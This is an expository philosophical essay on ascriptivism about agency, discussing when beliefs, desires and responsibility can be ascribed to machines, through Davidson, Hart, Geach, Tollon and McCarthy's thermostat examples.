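# Ascriptivism about agency: explaining machines by beliefs and desires without saying that these exist

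## What it means to ascribe beliefs and desires to a machine

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to or in. According to ascriptivism about agency, a thing is an agent if people can correctly ascribe to it beliefs and desires that explain what it does. They do not have to find those states inside it first. Ascribing a belief in this sense means crediting something with it, whereas a technician who reads out the contents of a memory chip is reporting what is there.

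Suppose a hospital's delivery robot normally carries parcels from the post room to the laboratory along a ground-floor corridor. One morning decorators have left their ladders across the corridor, so the robot goes round by the courtyard and arrives late. A receptionist explains the detour to a visitor by saying that the robot believes the corridor is blocked and wants to deliver the parcel. This satisfies the visitor, although neither of them knows anything about the robot's software. But it is unclear what the receptionist has claimed, and whether it could be true of a machine.

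### Actions and mere events

The explanation treats the detour as something the robot did. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to my raising my arm than the arm's going up. On a common reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, my arm's rising is only sometimes an action (it may rise because someone is tickling me in my sleep), and a theory of action has to identify the further factor that makes it one. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong adds two more movements that are not actions, a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain and a leg kicking after a tap on the knee.

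The robot's path has the same ambiguity. A porter might have shoved it into the courtyard, or a jammed wheel might have taken it there, and the track on the floor plan could look much the same. Wong separates this ambiguity from the prior question of whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have rarely needed to ask that question, because they mostly discuss healthy adult humans. They do need to ask it about a robot, and they can't answer it by contrasting normal running with faults, since a washing machine has both.

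### Beliefs, desires and the standard account

Philosophers use "believe" to mean simply taking something to be the case. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the mundane belief that one has a head, and most of a person's beliefs are out of mind at any given moment. Belief and desire are both "propositional attitudes", stances towards something that a sentence could express. One person may believe that the parcel is in the laboratory while another only wants it to be. The two attitudes differ in their direction of fit, which the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Direction of Fit* (2013) describes as mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. A robot that takes a clear corridor to be blocked is in error, but a robot that wants the parcel in the laboratory is not in error just because the parcel is still in the post room.

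According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make herself a cup. Without the words "one believes", the theory would imply that a woman with a tendency to stutter wants to stutter, and that a robot with a worn wheel wants to drift left. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, or to something's appearing good. On a pleasure theory, a robot that feels nothing has no desires, however reliably it makes deliveries.

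The standard account of action, which goes back to Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), explains an action by a desire for some end and a belief about how the action would serve it. Larry went to Gus the barber because he wanted a haircut and believed that he could get one there. Davidson also claims that this desire and belief caused the action, since Larry may have had several such pairs that would make sense of the trip. Perhaps he also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, what makes this true, according to Davidson, is that only the first pair caused the trip.

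The robot could be in Larry's position. Suppose its battery is low and there is a charging point in the courtyard. A desire to recharge and a belief that the charger is there would make sense of the detour just as well as the receptionist's explanation does. On the standard account, one explanation may be right and the other wrong, depending on what went on in the robot.

Davidson saw that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. For example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip slips, but he does not let go intentionally. Defenders of the causal account therefore usually say that the right states must cause the behaviour "in the right way", and philosophers have long disputed what that way is. Many later versions of the account also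 put an intention between the belief-desire pair and the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that most defenders of the account are realists about these states, in that they think it appropriate to ascribe a belief only if the agent has the right internal state with the right content.

### Behaviourism, and the difference between predicting and understanding

One way to avoid asking about the inside of the robot is to consider only its outward behaviour, as behaviourism does. John Watson, behaviourism's early champion in psychology, said the theoretical goal of the science was "prediction and control". B. F. Skinner later explained behaviour by its history of rewards. For example, a hungry rat that gets food when it presses a lever under a light will press the lever more often when the light is on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes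 these programmes for psychology from analytical behaviourism, a theory about what mental words mean. An analytical behaviourist takes the receptionist's first clause to describe a set of tendencies, such as that the robot turns off at the junction and would do so again if someone sent it back. On this view, the word "believes" does not refer to any further state behind the tendencies.

Two objections badly damaged this theory. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that the translations never get rid of mental words. Turning up at the dentist's at two o'clock shows that I believe I have a two o'clock appointment only if I also want to keep it. Similarly, a robot that believed the corridor was blocked but wanted to test its bumpers would drive straight at the ladders. So no behaviour belongs to a belief on its own, and a behaviourist would have to translate a whole group of mental terms at once. The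 other objection is that people who explain a man's behaviour by his jealousy usually mean that the jealousy caused it. But if his jealousy just is his tendency to behave jealously, then, as Braddon-Mitchell (1998) observes in *Behaviourism, analytic*, it cannot cause that pattern of behaviour, since nothing causes itself.

Treating prediction as the goal also raises a worry, because someone can predict an action without understanding it. Suppose a porter has noticed that the robot goes by the courtyard every Tuesday at ten. He can predict the detour perfectly but has no idea why it happens. The receptionist knows that the decorators come on Tuesdays, and she can say what the robot will do if they switch to Thursdays or leave a gap wide enough to pass. A behaviourist may answer that the porter only needs a longer table of observations. That is partly fair, since the receptionist's advantage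 so far is only that she can make more predictions. But she gets them from two ascriptions rather than a table, and she also knows what the detour was for. Davidson and his opponents agreed that giving an agent's reason shows what the action had in its favour from the agent's point of view. They disagreed about whether it also gives a cause.

### From describing to ascribing

Ascriptivists rely on the same behavioural evidence as behaviourists, but they don't translate words like "believes" and "wants" into descriptions of behaviour. They keep these words in their explanations and ascribe beliefs and desires together. The best-known source of the idea is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational and ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes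 an instrumentalist version, on which it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a thing when doing so supports successful predictions, and there is no separate question of whether the thing is an agent. Dennett wrote that his definition of intentional systems "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires" (quoted in Datteri 2025, *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*).

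Wong compares the two ways of studying agency to two professions. A physiologist wants to know which mechanisms enable an organism to act. A field biologist who meets an unknown species has only its behaviour to go on, and asks whether that behaviour makes sense without agency. A known weakness of the field biologist's method is that people ascribe too much agency. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people moving geometrical shapes, and the viewers explained the movements by beliefs and desires. An ascriptivist must therefore explain when an ascription is correct as well as natural. People disagree about how simple a machine can be and still warrant such ascriptions; John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was prepared to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.

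Wong also objects that if a system met every behavioural test, but investigators then found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency, people would surely take the ascription back. Perhaps they would, but other cases prompt the opposite intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even for someone who knows almost nothing about what is in his head. Neither case proves much, but together they show that the disagreement is over whether a discovery about a system's internal workings could be reason to withdraw an ascription that its behaviour fully supports.

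### Four things the receptionist might mean

"The robot believes the corridor is blocked" can express at least four different claims, and much confusion about machine belief comes from switching between them.

The receptionist may mean that *there is such a state in the robot*, something that represents the corridor as blocked and helps to steer the robot. Philosophers who hold that this is what belief is, including Jerry Fodor, often picture a stored sentence, but the representation could also be a map. A delivery robot is more likely to have a map, which has the advantage that one change alters many things together. Marking the corridor as closed, for example, also changes the distances of all routes through it. On this view, storing a representation is not enough for belief. The representation must also be available for inference and for choosing means to ends, so the robot does not believe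 the words "corridor blocked" if they sit in a log file that the route planner never reads.

Even people who examine a machine's internal workings disagree about whether it has beliefs and desires. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, denied that any artificial system of the time met the standard account's demands, arguing that the systems' representations came from developers and had not emerged from the systems themselves. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that language agents, programs built around a language model that keep representations in ordinary language, have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. The disagreement is partly about whether a representation's origin matters or only its use. A robot whose engineers wrote its map format would fail Longin's test but might still use the map exactly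 as a believer would.

She may mean instead that the robot is *correctly interpretable as believing it*. According to interpretivism, to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Her sentence is then literally true if the best interpretation of the robot's behaviour includes that belief, however the robot is wired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, so understood, to the equator. The Congo truly lies on the equator, though no red stripe runs through it. *Précis of Mind Ascribed* (Mölder 2018) describes two extreme views of the role of interpretation. On one, interpretation is a helpful but dispensable guide to states that exist anyway, so her sentence would again be about a state in the robot. On the other, interpretation alone determines what is believed. Mölder takes a position between the two, on which no full account of having a belief can leave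 out interpretation, but objective facts and standards constrain it.

Or she may mean that it is *as if the robot believed it*. People say that Donald Duck thinks the chipmunks want to steal his pancakes, without supposing that he really has thoughts. Fictionalism treats talk of a machine's beliefs in the same way, as a useful pretence that is not literally true. Instrumentalism is similar, but compares such talk to a scientific instrument rather than a story. Datteri describes the instrumentalist as someone who decides to postulate beliefs to predict the robot's behaviour, much as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument without believing it.

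Finally, she may *take no position* on whether the robot really believes anything. This differs from pretence, since someone who is pretending has already decided that the sentence is not literally true. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers coins a term that suits such a speaker. He credits language models with "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything.

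Suppose technicians open the robot and find no map and no marker for the corridor, only a network whose activity they cannot divide into a belief about ladders and a desire about parcels. If the receptionist meant that the robot contained such a state, she has to withdraw her claim or at least doubt it. If she meant that the robot could correctly be interpreted as believing, she can keep her claim. If she was only speaking as if the robot had beliefs, she never asserted that it contained what the technicians failed to find. If she had taken no position, she now has some evidence, but its strength depends on what a belief is, and she may have no view on that either.

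Datteri doubts that all four speakers are attributing a belief. He argues that attributing a state to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so someone who is pretending or suspending judgement says the sentence without attributing the state. If he is right, much of what passes for ascribing beliefs to machines is not ascription.

Ordinary people disagree about whether robots have thoughts and intentions. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish speakers to choose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots. Of these, 71.2 per cent chose "Today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions", 24.2 per cent chose "I don't know", and 4.5 per cent (three people) chose the statement that robots have thoughts and intentions. When asked whether any robot, including future ones, could in principle have them, 51.5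 per cent said no, 30.3 per cent did not know and 18.2 per cent said yes. Few people changed their minds after answering fifteen questions about the nature of thinking. The study was a pilot with a convenience sample, and its options did not separate people who happily talk as if robots had thoughts from people who object to such talk, since both would have chosen the denial. But about a quarter of the sample suspended judgement about today's robots, which a yes-or-no question would have hidden.

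### Ascribing a belief and ascribing responsibility

The word "ascriptivism" also names a view about sentences that say who did something. Suppose the late parcel held a tissue sample that spoiled, and someone in the laboratory says "the robot did it". In a 1949 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart claimed that such sentences are used mainly to ascribe responsibility for what happened, not to describe anything. Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, named the view while attacking it. Hart accepted the criticism and disowned his essay, which Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, thinks was a mistake. Mölder's ascription theory, by contrast, is ascriptivism about mental states, and concerns what it takes to have a belief rather than who is to blame.

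In everyday life, either kind of ascription can be made without the other. A dog may believe that its owner is at the door, but nobody holds it responsible for barking. A courier firm may have to pay for a late parcel even though no one on its staff had any belief about that parcel. So the receptionist can be right about what the robot believed and wanted while it remains open whether the robot, its manufacturer or the decorators are responsible for the spoiled sample. Fabio Tollon's proposal about artificial agents ties agency to that question of responsibility.

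## Agency as the ascription of responsibility

Tollon's proposal derives from Hart's 1949 essay "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", which was about people. Suppose we see Smith's hand strike a woman and say "Smith hit her". Hart held that such sentences are "primarily utterances with which we confess or admit liability, make accusations, or ascribe responsibility" (quoted in Duarte d'Almeida), even though they look like reports of what happened.

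### Hart's comparison with the law

Hart modelled his account on the way lawyers handle concepts such as contract. A student of English law learns that a valid contract needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance, sometimes a written memorandum, and "consideration", meaning something given in return. But knowing this list is not enough to understand what a contract is, because a court may still find that there is no valid contract when all the conditions hold. The student also has to learn what can follow the word "unless", such as "one party tricked the other into signing". Hart found no ordinary English word for this feature, so he called such concepts "defeasible", a term from property law for an interest that stays intact unless some event ends it.

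Hart thought that claims about who did what work in the same way. We might say of Smith, "He hit her", and then learn that he was hammering in a nail and she got in the way, that she was about to hit him with a hammer, that a bully forced him, or that he is mad. According to Hart, in each case we would take back "he hit her", or at least qualify it, though nobody disputes that we saw his hand strike her. He concluded that our first judgement can't have merely described those facts, since we withdrew or qualified it when they hadn't changed.

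Hart rejected another explanation of the withdrawal, on which every defence shows that the same psychological ingredient was missing, and an action is simply a movement with that ingredient. The causal account of action suggests this explanation for the nail case, because no desire to hit her caused the blow. But Hart's defences seem too varied to fit it. A man who strikes in self-defence wants to land the blow and believes that it will stop his attacker, so on the causal account nothing is missing.

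However, the self-defence case may count against Hart instead. We can naturally say that Smith did hit her, and that he had to. The Oxford philosopher Austin (1956) distinguished justifications, in which we accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad, from excuses, in which we admit that it was bad but accept only part of the responsibility, or none. Someone accused of dropping the tea-tray may justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp. In Austin's account, the speaker begins either reply by agreeing that they dropped the tray. So a good defence can remove the blame without requiring us to withdraw "you dropped it".

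Hart's inference also has a gap. If we withdraw a judgement while the observed facts stand, the judgement must have gone beyond those facts, but it may still have described something we had not observed. For example, a man who sees steam under a door and says that the kettle is boiling will take it back when he learns that someone is in the shower, but his statement was still a description of the kettle.

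### Geach's three objections

Geach had some sympathy with what drove people to ascriptivism. Philosophers had tried to explain voluntary action as movement that starts from an inner act of will, but nobody could say what these acts were, and he agreed that the attempt was hopeless. The ascriptivists, as he read them, escaped by denying that "he did it on purpose" describes causes or is even true or false. On their view, someone who says it is taking up a quasi-moral attitude towards the man. The view was also attractive because no science of human movement could contradict such an ascription, which doesn't describe anything. Likewise, somebody who held a robot responsible would have no reason to disagree with an engineer's complete account of its circuits.

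Geach's first objection was that the view fits very few actions. People do hundreds of things on purpose every day, such as putting the kettle on or crossing to the sunny side of the street, and it would be absurdly solemn to talk about excusing or imputing them. He thought that poorly chosen examples had misled ascriptivists. George Pitcher made much the same complaint in the same year, pointing out that a man's hitting a woman is wrong, or looks wrong, before any philosophical analysis.

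His next objection was that people can blame someone for an act without thinking it voluntary. He told the story of a community that punished all killing with death, even accidental killing. A man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demanded his life. The chief told the man to stand under the tree and said to the brother, "Now you climb up and fall off and break his neck!" The brother declined. He may have gone on thinking that the man deserved to die, but he plainly understood the difference between falling on someone deliberately and simply falling. The brother therefore held the man responsible for the death without thinking that he had caused it on purpose. He could not have thought this if calling an act voluntary were only a way of holding someone responsible for it.

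The objection that made the paper famous concerns the word "if". Someone who says "if Smith hit her on purpose, he knew that she was there" accuses Smith of nothing. The speaker may even be about to argue that he is innocent. Now consider this argument, which has the form Geach used:

1. If Smith hit her on purpose, he knew that she was there.
2. Smith hit her on purpose.
3. Therefore, he knew that she was there.

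The argument is valid: nobody can accept both premises and sensibly reject the conclusion. But it is valid only if "hit her on purpose" means the same in both premises. According to the ascriptivist, we use the words in the second premise to hold Smith responsible. We can't be using them that way in the first premise, because nobody is holding him responsible there. The ascriptivist must therefore say that the words change their meaning between the premises, and that the argument is no better than "if he is by a bank, his feet are wet; he is by a bank, where he keeps his savings; so his feet are wet". Duarte d'Almeida distinguishes a second difficulty, which is that if the second premise is neither true nor false, it is hard to see how it can be a premise at all.

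Geach traced the mistake to a confusion, which the logician Gottlob Frege had exposed, between predicating something of a thing and asserting it of that thing. We can predicate "on purpose" of Smith's blow inside an "if" clause without asserting anything about the blow. Geach therefore thought that we must explain the act of calling the blow deliberate by what "deliberate" means, not the reverse. He brought the same charge against philosophers who said that to call something bad is just to condemn it, or that to call a statement true is just to endorse it. To show how easily anyone could produce such theories, he made one up, on which to call a man happy is not to describe his condition but to "macarize" him (an obscure verb for calling people happy). John Searle published a similar argument at about the same time.

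An ascriptivist might try to repair the argument by reading both premises as claims about what is right. The first premise would then be that if it is right to hold Smith responsible for hitting her, he knew that she was there. This restores the single meaning but removes the sharp contrast between ascribing and stating, because a person can assert, deny or suppose that it is right to hold Smith responsible. The repair also changes the meaning of the first premise. In the palm tree case, it was right by the brother's code to hold the falling man responsible whether or not he knew that anybody was below, so the repaired premise can be false where the original is true.

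Geach himself thought that ascribing an act to someone does describe its cause. He noted that the Greek words for "cause" and "responsible" are related. But he did not mean a cause in David Hume's sense, where one event regularly follows another. Hume had defined the will as an impression that we feel when we "knowingly give rise to" a new movement of the body or perception of the mind, and Geach thought that those four words already contained the whole idea of the voluntary. On his view, what we knowingly give rise to is a single event, with no earlier inner event that produces it. He admitted that he had no general account of causation, so it remains unclear what would have to be true of a machine for it to knowingly give rise to a detour. His three objections do not depend on this part of the paper.

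### Whether Hart should have given it up

Hart left the essay out of his 1968 collection *Punishment and Responsibility*, citing Geach's and Pitcher's criticisms of it. In an interview twenty years later, he said that the essay contained useful and true things, but that it had been a mistake to treat the statement that someone did something as an ascription rather than a description.

Duarte d'Almeida argues that Hart had no reason to give up his view in response to Geach's argument. Hart believed that people who say "he did it" are typically ascribing responsibility. He also believed that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions gives the meaning of "he did it". Geach showed that a theory of what a word means can't be inferred from what speakers do when they utter it. This would undermine Hart's argument if he had based his view of the meaning on what speakers do, but he based it on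 defeasibility. The evidence is that Hart drew the same conclusion about contracts without ever suggesting that the word "contract" goes with a special non-descriptive act of speech.

Hart also held that the same words can be used in different ways. A father who hands his son a gold watch and says "this is yours" gives it to him by saying so, but a landowner who points to a field and tells his visitors "this is mine" is only informing them. Hart allowed that verbs of action have an important descriptive use too, especially in the present and future tenses. These concessions would be odd for someone who held the theory that Geach attacked.

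This does not show that Hart's essay was right, and Duarte d'Almeida does not say it was. He grants that anyone who denies that "he did it" is a description must still explain what it means in a clause beginning with "if", which Hart never did. He also observes that Hart treated "not descriptive" and "not definable by necessary and sufficient conditions" as the same thing, but leaves open whether that was justified. It seems not to have been, since nobody has a satisfactory list of conditions for being a game, yet "they are playing a game" describes what the children are doing. Defeasibility may show that "he did it" has no tidy definition, but that is weaker than Hart's conclusion that it is not a description.

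The idea of defeasibility has fared well. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, complained that people were using the unhappy history of Hart's essay as an excuse to dismiss the idea, although even Hart's critics had found it the most agreeable part of the essay. Some of them wanted a better exposition, in which the meaning of a claim lies in the moves that people may make for and against it, as in a game. Loui thought that later work had largely supplied one. On such an account, someone who makes a defeasible claim is entitled to it until an opponent produces a defeater. This suits the delivery robot fairly well, since we may say that it went round by the courtyard until somebody shows that a porter pushed it or that a technician was steering it from another room.

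Loui also thought that Hart's link between acts and responsibility was less mistaken than its critics supposed. Gardner (2008) believes that Hart disowned the essay too hastily, and in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* he offers a sense of "responsible" that makes the link more plausible. Responsibility in this basic sense is the ability to answer for oneself, by giving a justification or an excuse that others can at least understand. It has no special connection with blame. We can ask "Why did you do that?" about putting the kettle on just as well as about hitting someone, so Geach's complaint about everyday actions becomes much weaker.

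Gardner's sense of responsibility also separates actions from mere events in many cases. If A hits B, and B topples over and knocks C down, B has no reasons to give for knocking C down (unless he could be asked why he didn't shout a warning). If A's blow provokes B to lash out at C by mistake, B does have to explain himself. But even in this mild sense, someone can act without being responsible for the act. Gardner describes a man who has checked twenty times that his door is locked and goes back to look again. Going back is certainly his action, but because he acts under a compulsion, he can't give the kind of reason that answering for oneself requires, and Gardner says that he is not responsible for it. Defeasibility survives from Hart's essay, as does a close but imperfect connection between acting and being answerable.

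### Tollon's version for machines

Tollon argues in *Artificial Systems*, a 2023 conference paper, that agency is something we ascribe rather than discover in the world, because when we ask about agency we want to know whether the agent is responsible for what it does. For machines, he combines this with the idea that we may ascribe whatever beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour, while staying agnostic about whether it really has them.

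His column "Acting Machines" uses the example of robot football, which shows how these ideas could work together. Robots already compete at RoboCup, an international competition whose long-term goal is a robot team that can beat the best human side by 2050. Suppose that a robot striker has what looks like a clear shot, but passes. A spectator says that it wanted its side to score and believed that the goalkeeper had the shot covered. This explains the pass and gives her reason to expect a shot the next time the goalkeeper strays. She can say this without having any opinion on whether there are beliefs inside the striker.

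Later in the match the striker charges into an opponent and breaks its leg. Did the striker do this in the full sense that would make it an agent? On Tollon's approach, we should answer by asking why we want to know and what we ought to do, rather than by looking for a special property in the machine. The referee could send the striker off, the league could fine the team, or the engineers could be required to change the program before the next match. We would still have to decide which of these to do, however closely we inspected the striker.

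Tollon claims three advantages for this approach. First, it puts practical questions first, so people can discuss how machines ought to fit into their lives before agreeing on metaphysical criteria of agency. This helps the league, which needs its rule about fouls before next season. Second, it brings the philosophy of action to bear on "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine does harm and it is unclear whether anyone can fairly answer for it. Most of the literature on these gaps draws on ethics, but some cases may depend on whether the machine acted at all. If the striker merely skidded on a wet patch, its collision is no more puzzling than a falling branch. Third, the approach directs attention to the institutions and practices around a machine as well as to its hardware, such as the rules and the referee that make the striker's charge a foul.

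All three are good reasons to ask the practical question, but weaker reasons to think that the answer settles whether the striker is an agent. People ask whether a bridge is sound because they want to cross it, but wanting to cross it does not make it sound. Similarly, we may care about agency because we care about responsibility, even if agency does not consist in responsibility. Letting our reasons decide the matter is also risky. The company that built the striker might have an excellent reason to want it to count as an agent, because the company would then not have to pay. Tollon can reply that this is a bad reason and that only good ones count. But he then has to say what makes something a good reason for calling a thing an agent, and an obvious candidate is that the thing really did act.

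The word "responsible" also has many senses, which Gardner recounts that Hart himself reduced to four or five in the 1960s. The wet patch may be causally responsible for the collision, but nobody thinks it is an agent. If Tollon means liability to blame or penalty, the palm tree case shows that a community can impose it for pure accidents. If he means being able to answer for oneself, the example of the man at the door shows that an agent may lack this ability for a particular act. Whether any machine has it is a further question about real cases.

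### Whether Geach's objections apply to Tollon

Geach was attacking people who said that ascriptions are neither true nor false. Somebody who explains behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires need not say that. The argument "If the striker believes that the goalkeeper has moved, it will shoot; it does believe this; so it will shoot" is valid as long as "believes" has the same sense throughout. An interpretivist can use the word that way, since interpretivists hold that an ascription may be correct or incorrect. Tollon's agnostic can't assert the second premise in the full sense of "believes" while declining to say whether the striker believes anything. She needs a weaker sense, such as Chalmers's quasi-belief. If she uses it in both premises, Geach's objection about "if" doesn't apply to her.

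The other two objections apply to the claim about responsibility, not to the ascription of beliefs and desires. A robot striker does many things that nobody would think of penalising or praising, such as trotting back to the halfway line. The spectator can explain these just as she explained the pass. If these are actions, being an agent does not depend on whether blame is in question. A league with a harsh code could also penalise a robot for a skid, as the brother wanted to punish a fall, even though everyone involved knew that the robot had done nothing on purpose.

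Tollon could answer that he meant responsibility only as the reason for having a concept of agency, not as a test for each movement. Duarte d'Almeida mentions several later philosophers who also looked for a more defensible link, trying to explain action through some carefully defined notion of responsibility. But on this reading, the explanatory ascriptions, rather than responsibility, must determine which things are agents. They can do so only if there is some standard for when it is right to say that a machine believes or wants something. John McCarthy proposed such a standard in the 1970s.

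## McCarthy's conditions for saying that a machine believes

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, asked when it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs, and how to define belief well enough that a program could one day use the concept. He wanted a standard partly because he hoped to build programs that would themselves ascribe beliefs. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know.

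### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He calls the ascription useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it. An ascription may make sense and still be useless. Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) gives the example of a light switch, which we could treat as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that we want it to. This description is coherent, but we understand switches well enough without it.

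*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular article by McCarthy, helps explain the phrase "the same information". It discusses the sentence "The dog wants to go out". McCarthy thought this sentence useful because it is connected with the dog's past behaviour, its future behaviour and its nervous system, and because it corresponds in an informative way to similar sentences about people. It doesn't just report something the dog did, since we can tell what the dog wants from many different signs. It also makes no specific prediction, and few of us know enough about dogs' nervous systems for it to be a claim about those. Nor does it commit the speaker to saying that the dog knows it is a dog. So the information seems to lie in these connections, and the dog need not have a person's inner life. Someone who thinks that "Nora wants to go out" also tells us about Nora's conscious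 feelings will find the condition much harder for a machine to meet.

McCarthy added that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. If we have the complete listing of a program, we can in principle find out what it will do by simulating it and its surroundings, without any concept of belief. But the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and we usually can't observe what state the program is in. Nor will any finite number of simulations give us a general statement about its behaviour. McCarthy thought that we ascribe beliefs to cope with these limits on what we can find out.

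One of McCarthy's examples is a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If a user complains that it won't run his program, perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. We can often test these guesses while knowing very little about how the system works internally. McCarthy concluded that ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely.

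The ascriptions may still be true. A programmer ignores the transistors in a computer and says nothing false by doing so. McCarthy made this comparison himself, but noted that the programmer's level of description completely determines a program's outcome, whereas a description of somebody's beliefs and goals never fully predicts what they will do.

### The thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The simplest ascription gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It gives the thermostat no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on and what the thermostat itself believes. We also need not say that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold", since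 those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat's.

McCarthy admitted that he meant the thermostat example partly as a provocation, and that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to study it. The wiring diagram is enough to show how a particular thermostat works. Ascribing beliefs and a goal adds a description that covers thermostats in general. One thermostat may sense the temperature with a strip of two metals and another with an electronic component, so their diagrams may have little in common, but the same three beliefs and goal fit both.

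Ascribing beliefs also lets us describe a mistake made by a device that is working properly. McCarthy quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. When the upstairs of his own house became too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or another mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, because the cause was a stuck valve that kept a controller from turning off the flow of water. An engineer could have listed the same possible faults without the word "believed", so the gain here was small, as McCarthy said it was for thermostats generally.

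John Searle rejected the whole approach because it attributes beliefs to thermostats. Chalmers is more accommodating in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he says that a thermostat may lack beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly has representations.

McCarthy preferred to consider each mental quality separately rather than ask whether the thermostat has a mind. He argued that if we define a mind as having most of the qualities of the human mind, we'll conclude that present machines have no minds, and lose the help that everyday psychology could give us in understanding them. He also refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". In a draft of the 1983 article, he compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Someone who only ever counted single things would not need numbers, but leaving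 out zero and one would make a theory of numbers worse.

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, which also let him be strict about particular ascriptions. He thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much, because their beliefs were almost all about particular positions. None of them could represent the general point that Black has a weak pawn and that White may be able to exploit it, which helped explain why they played badly. He also thought that judging a machine morally would require, among other things, a theory on which it could believe that its action would harm someone, and that no machine of the time had such beliefs. So in his scheme a machine can have beliefs and goals long before anyone can sensibly blame it, whereas Tollon starts from responsibility.

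### Defining a concept inside a rough theory

Beliefs and goals are hard to define, partly, McCarthy thought, because of the kinds of definition people had tried. The first of his two alternatives is *definition relative to an approximate theory*. In his example, two ski instructors discuss a pupil's fall. One says that the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other says that he fell because his weight wasn't on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing that treats the knees and the weight as separate things, so they can imagine changing one while the other stays the same, without having to imagine a whole world that differs from ours only in the pupil's knees.

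McCarthy wanted to treat deliberate action in the same way. A machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. But perhaps no single change to the machine's memory would alter one intention and nothing else. The concept would then have a clear meaning in the rough theory but seem to have none when we looked at the circuits.

In symbols, let T be a detailed theory of the delivery robot, with states s, and let T′ be the rough theory of its beliefs and goals, with states s′. McCarthy writes atp(s, T′) when the rough theory applies to state s, and corr(s, s′) when s′ corresponds to s. He then requires that

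∀s (atp(s, T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s, s′))

∀s ∀s′ (corr(s, s′) ⊃ f(s) = f′(s′))

The first line means that wherever the rough theory applies, one of its states corresponds to the detailed state. The second means that the two theories agree about certain quantities f, such as which way the robot turns. But T′ may contain functions g′ that match nothing natural in T, and "did it deliberately" may be one of these.

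McCarthy illustrated the "what if" part with numbers. Suppose that u = f(x, y, z), that f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that x, y and z are all now 1. Within the theory, u would be 5 if x were 2, because we change x and leave y and z alone. Someone might object that in the real world changing x would also change y, so that u would not be 5.

This helps with the robot that had two possible reasons for its detour, a blocked corridor and a charging point in the courtyard. If our theory treats these beliefs as separate, we can ask whether the robot would still have gone by the courtyard if it had believed that the corridor was clear. If so, the receptionist's explanation looks doubtful. This gives us something close to Davidson's distinction between a reason that someone merely has and the reason they act on, without looking for the cause inside the robot. However, another theory might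 divide up the robot's beliefs differently and give another answer. McCarthy accepted this, but hoped that people could settle questions within a theory even while they disagreed about whether to accept the theory as a whole.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs at once

McCarthy's other tool is *second-order structural definition*. It is structural because it assigns beliefs to a machine's internal states. He found definitions by behaviour alone awkward for much the same reason as Chisholm did. Behaviour may not reveal a belief, since I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. For a machine that we understand, we can write down which beliefs go with which states, using a formula B(s, p) to mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. But McCarthy could not see how to write a single formula that would work for every machine, and thought it impossible.

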